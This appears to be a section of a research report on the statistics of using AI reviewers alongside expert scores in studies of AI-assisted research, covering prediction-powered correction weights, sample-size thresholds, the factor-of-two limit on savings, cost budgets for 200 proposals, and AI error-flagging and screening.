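The shared correction in that example relies on the judge's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the method for pass/fail judgements. Researchers estimate how often the judge passes good answers and fails bad ones, then use those rates to estimate the true pass rate from the judge's verdicts. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that prediction-powered inference is more precise than this method in large samples.

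The correction is needed even when the AI and the experts agree closely. In simulations, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because even a small bias looks statistically significant when the scores have little noise.

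### What one expert score is worth

The simple correction can be less precise than using the expert scores alone. If AI and expert scores are equally spread out and have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the difference between them is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of the expert scores. With a ρ of 0.31, that is 1.38 times, so the AI scores would add noise.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this problem by giving the AI scores a weight, *w*:

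corrected average = average expert score in the sample + w × (average AI score of all write-ups − average AI score in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the AI. Any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, so researchers can choose the one that gives the most precision. Let σ_E and σ_A be the standard deviations of the expert and AI scores, and *n* the number of write-ups in the expert sample. If the AI has scored an unlimited number of write-ups, the variance of the corrected average is:

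(σ_E² − 2wρσ_Eσ_A + w²σ_A²) ÷ n

This is smallest when w = ρσ_E ÷ σ_A, which gives σ_E²(1 − ρ²) ÷ n. Experts working alone would need n ÷ (1 − ρ²) scores to be equally precise, so each expert score counts as 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²) scores:

| Correlation between AI and expert scores | What each expert score counts as |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 |

The correlation here is the Pearson correlation between AI and expert scores within one arm. In the earlier comparison on economics papers, GPT-5 Pro's Pearson correlation with the experts was 0.34, which makes each expert score worth 1.13 expert scores used without the AI scores. Opus 5's correlation of at least 0.56 on conceptual arguments would make each worth about 1.5.

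TASTE reports how often a model picks the better of two safety proposals, so its results must be converted to ρ. If AI and expert scores both follow bell curves, the chance that they put two random proposals in the same order is 0.5 + arcsin(ρ) ÷ π. Fable 5's accuracy of 60% then corresponds to a ρ of about 0.31 and a gain of about 11%. Because that accuracy has a margin of error of 10 points, the gain could be anywhere from zero to about 50%.

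The conversion also treats TASTE's pairs as random, but Baig and colleagues kept only pairs that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, which should be easier to judge. If the scores had a standard deviation of one point and every pair were exactly two points apart, 60% accuracy would correspond to a ρ of only 0.18 and a gain of 3%. Noise in the researchers' preferences instead makes the conversion understate the gain, because a model that judges quality well is still marked wrong when the researcher made a mistake. The 11% is therefore only a rough guide.

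Noise in expert scores limits how much even a perfect AI reviewer can help. If two experts' scores have a correlation of *r* and their errors are independent, a reviewer that knew the true quality would make each expert score count as 1 ÷ (1 − *r*) scores. Before discussion, two TASTE researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.09. A perfect reviewer would then make each researcher's score count for only about 10% more, because the researchers can't know that it is perfect and have to check it against their own noisy judgements. Fable 5 may not have reached this limit, since its 60% comes from unusually clear cases.

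### Small expert samples

In practice, researchers have to estimate the best weight from the same few expert scores they are trying to supplement. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *No Free Lunch* that, with this estimated weight and scores that follow bell curves, the AI scores help only when ρ is greater than 1 ÷ √(n − 2). With a ρ of 0.31, that requires at least 13 expert scores per arm.

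This threshold applies to the simplest version, which uses the same expert scores to choose the weight and to calculate the average. That version is slightly biased and tends to produce confidence intervals that are too narrow. A safer version splits the expert sample in half, chooses the weight on one half, applies it to the other, then swaps them and averages the results. In this version, the AI scores make the estimate more precise only if ρ is above 1 ÷ √(n/2 − 2). When ρ is 0.31, that requires at least 25 expert scores per arm, and at 25 the gain is negligible.

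Arawjo recommends at least 15 human scores and considers the AI scores worthwhile if ρ² is at least 0.4, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.63. The AI reviewer is too poor to use if ρ² is below 0.2. The TASTE estimate of 0.31 for ρ gives a ρ² of about 0.1.

### When the saving can't exceed half

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that under some conditions no unbiased correction can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. In their setting, a model's answers are either right or wrong, an AI judge marks each one right or wrong, and experts check a random sample. The limit holds if the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers are.

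A judge can agree with experts on most answers and still save very little expert work. If a model gets 90 of 100 questions right and the judge grades 90 of the answers correctly, then in the best case the judge catches all ten wrong answers but also rejects ten right ones. Half of its rejections are mistakes, ρ² is 0.44 and each expert label counts as 1.8 labels. A judge that passed every answer would also be correct 90% of the time, but its verdicts would not help identify the wrong answers.

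The limit is higher if the judge is better at judging than the model is at answering. If the judge makes half as many errors as the model, each label could count as up to four. Dorner and colleagues think such gains are possible when checking a task is much easier than doing it. In their tests on exam questions and chatbot answers, each label usually counted as fewer than two, even with some judges stronger than the model they judged. The gain exceeded two mainly when the judge was far stronger. The tests used models from 2024 or earlier, but the proof doesn't depend on the choice of models.

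The proof would apply to a speedup study in which experts only decided whether each write-up was good enough, but it does not directly cover one that scores write-ups from 1 to 10. If experts passed 80% of the write-ups and the AI reviewer agreed with them at most 80% of the time, adding its verdicts would at most double the effective number of expert verdicts. With numerical scores, more than doubling the effective number of expert scores requires a ρ above 0.71, and none of the AI reviewers' correlations with experts in the previous paragraphs was that high.

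Later work tries to get more out of the same number of expert scores by choosing which outputs the experts read. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) recommends collecting more human ratings for the kinds of output where the AI predicts those ratings poorly. The sampling is then no longer uniformly random, so the limit of two no longer strictly applies. However, the gain depends on knowing where the AI is unreliable. According to *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025), it also depends on how large the cheap rater's errors are overall and how much the expensive rater's scores vary.

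Each write-up still needs a known chance of selection. If experts read half of the write-ups that several AI reviewers disagree on and a tenth of the others, each correction from the second group has to count five times as much. Otherwise, the average correction would mostly reflect the disputed write-ups.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) goes further and lets researchers check the results as expert labels come in. In simulations, the method's conclusions stayed valid when every AI judge was biased upwards, and when all the judges failed on the same items, about 8% of the total. Random human checks provide this protection, and better judges only reduce the number of checks needed. However, the target in the simulations was 500 to 1,500 human labels, far more than most speedup studies could collect.

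### A budget for 200 proposals

An AI review at AAAI-26 cost less than $1, and the Alignment journal expects to pay about $30 for a specialised report. Neither price is for a score, but adding a score to a review should cost little.

TASTE gives an idea of what experts cost. Four researchers each spent 90 minutes scoring the proposals for five questions and 60 minutes discussing and revising their scores. With three proposals per question, that comes to:

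4 × (90 + 60) minutes ÷ 15 proposals = 40 minutes of expert time per proposal

At $150 an hour, this is $100 per proposal. The proposals were only about 250 words, so a full write-up would cost much more.

Suppose a speedup study produces 200 such proposals, 100 in each arm. The AI reviewer can then score only 100 proposals per arm, not an unlimited number, which reduces its value. If experts score *n* of the *N* proposals in an arm, their scores count as:

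n ÷ (1 − ρ² × (1 − n ÷ N))

The table uses AI reviews at $1 each and expert scores with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. It assumes that the researchers know the best weight:

| Who scores the proposals | Cost | Equivalent expert scores per arm | 95% margin of error for the difference between arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts score all 200 | $20,000 | 100 | ±0.33 |
| Experts score 50, no AI | $5,000 | 25 | ±0.67 |
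| Experts score 50, AI scores 200, ρ = 0.31 | $5,200 | 27 | ±0.64 |
| Experts score 50, AI scores 200, ρ = 0.7 | $5,200 | 40 | ±0.53 |
| Experts score 50, AI scores 200, ρ = 0.9 | $5,200 | 64 | ±0.42 |

With a ρ of 0.31, the AI scores are worth about four more expert-scored proposals, or $400, and estimating the weight would use up most or all of that gain. With a ρ of 0.7, they are worth about $2,900. This easily justifies spending $200 on basic AI reviews, but not $6,000 on specialised reports unless their scores match expert scores much more closely. Using AI scores alone would cost $200, but the result could be wrong by the full differential bias, and nobody would know how large that was.

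Having fewer experts read each proposal may be a better use of $5,000. A researcher working alone spent about six minutes on each, so one reading of all 200 proposals would take 20 hours and cost $3,000. This is cheaper than having four researchers score and discuss 50 proposals, and is likely to compare the arms more precisely.

Both plans produce 200 ratings, so the raters' errors average out about equally, but reading each proposal only once covers four times as many proposals, which averages out more of the differences between them. The four researchers' discussions might make up for the smaller number of proposals, although in TASTE, discussion did not raise agreement unless the researchers were also strongly confident. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a similar result by Dorner and Hardt that, for some pairwise comparisons, labelling more items can be better than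 labelling the same items again if the budget is large enough.

The participants' time matters even more. If each proposal takes a participant four hours, also at $150 an hour, the 200 proposals cost $120,000 before anyone scores them. Having experts score only 50 brings the total to $125,200 and, with a ρ of 0.31, gives the same precision as 27 fully scored proposals per arm. A study with just those 27 per arm would cost $37,800. Even with a ρ of 0.9, a fully scored study of equal precision would be cheaper, at $89,600.

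For a given precision, it is cheapest to have experts score everything whenever:

cost of producing an output ÷ cost of an expert score > ρ² ÷ (1 − ρ²)

In this example the left-hand side is 6. The right-hand side is about 1 when ρ is 0.7 and 4.3 when ρ is 0.9, so premise 4 fails at both values, even though each AI review costs a hundredth as much as an expert score. AI scores are more useful when outputs are cheap to produce and expert readings are expensive, as when an automated system writes hundreds of long papers. They may also help when a study can't find enough qualified experts at any price.

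### Screening and flagging errors

AI reviewers can save experts time without supplying any scores. The Alignment journal, for example, plans to use a tool that flags mistakes. A false alarm would take up a few minutes of an editor's time, whereas a wrong score in a speedup study directly affects the result. Similarly, The Unjournal's working policy encourages evaluators to run extensive AI checks but discourages them from using AI for overall ratings.

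Some evidence suggests that this kind of help works. The Alignment journal's organisers describe an experiment at the medical journal *NEJM AI* in which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found problems in clinical trial papers that some human reviewers had missed, such as implausible reasons for the sample size. The editors tried this only on papers they already expected to accept. At ICLR 2025, an AI system privately suggested improvements to human reviews, for example where a comment was vague. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews, and blinded evaluators preferred the revised version 89% of the time.

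In a speedup study, experts could first score each write-up without AI help, then check the AI reviewer's list of possible errors and revise their scores if any were real. This might catch the mismatched numbers and faulty statistics that people often overlook. The researchers should keep both sets of scores, because the AI reviewer may be better at finding errors in one arm's longer appendices, which could lower that arm's revised scores. If the gap between the arms changed a lot after the revisions, they could look at which errors caused the change.

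Screening is riskier if it removes write-ups from the study. Suppose an AI reviewer rejects the weakest 20% of unassisted write-ups but only the weakest 5% of assisted ones before any expert reads them. The unassisted average would rise more than the assisted one, and AI help would look less useful than it was. Researchers can avoid this by keeping every write-up in the study and using the AI's warnings only to decide which ones experts are more likely to read.
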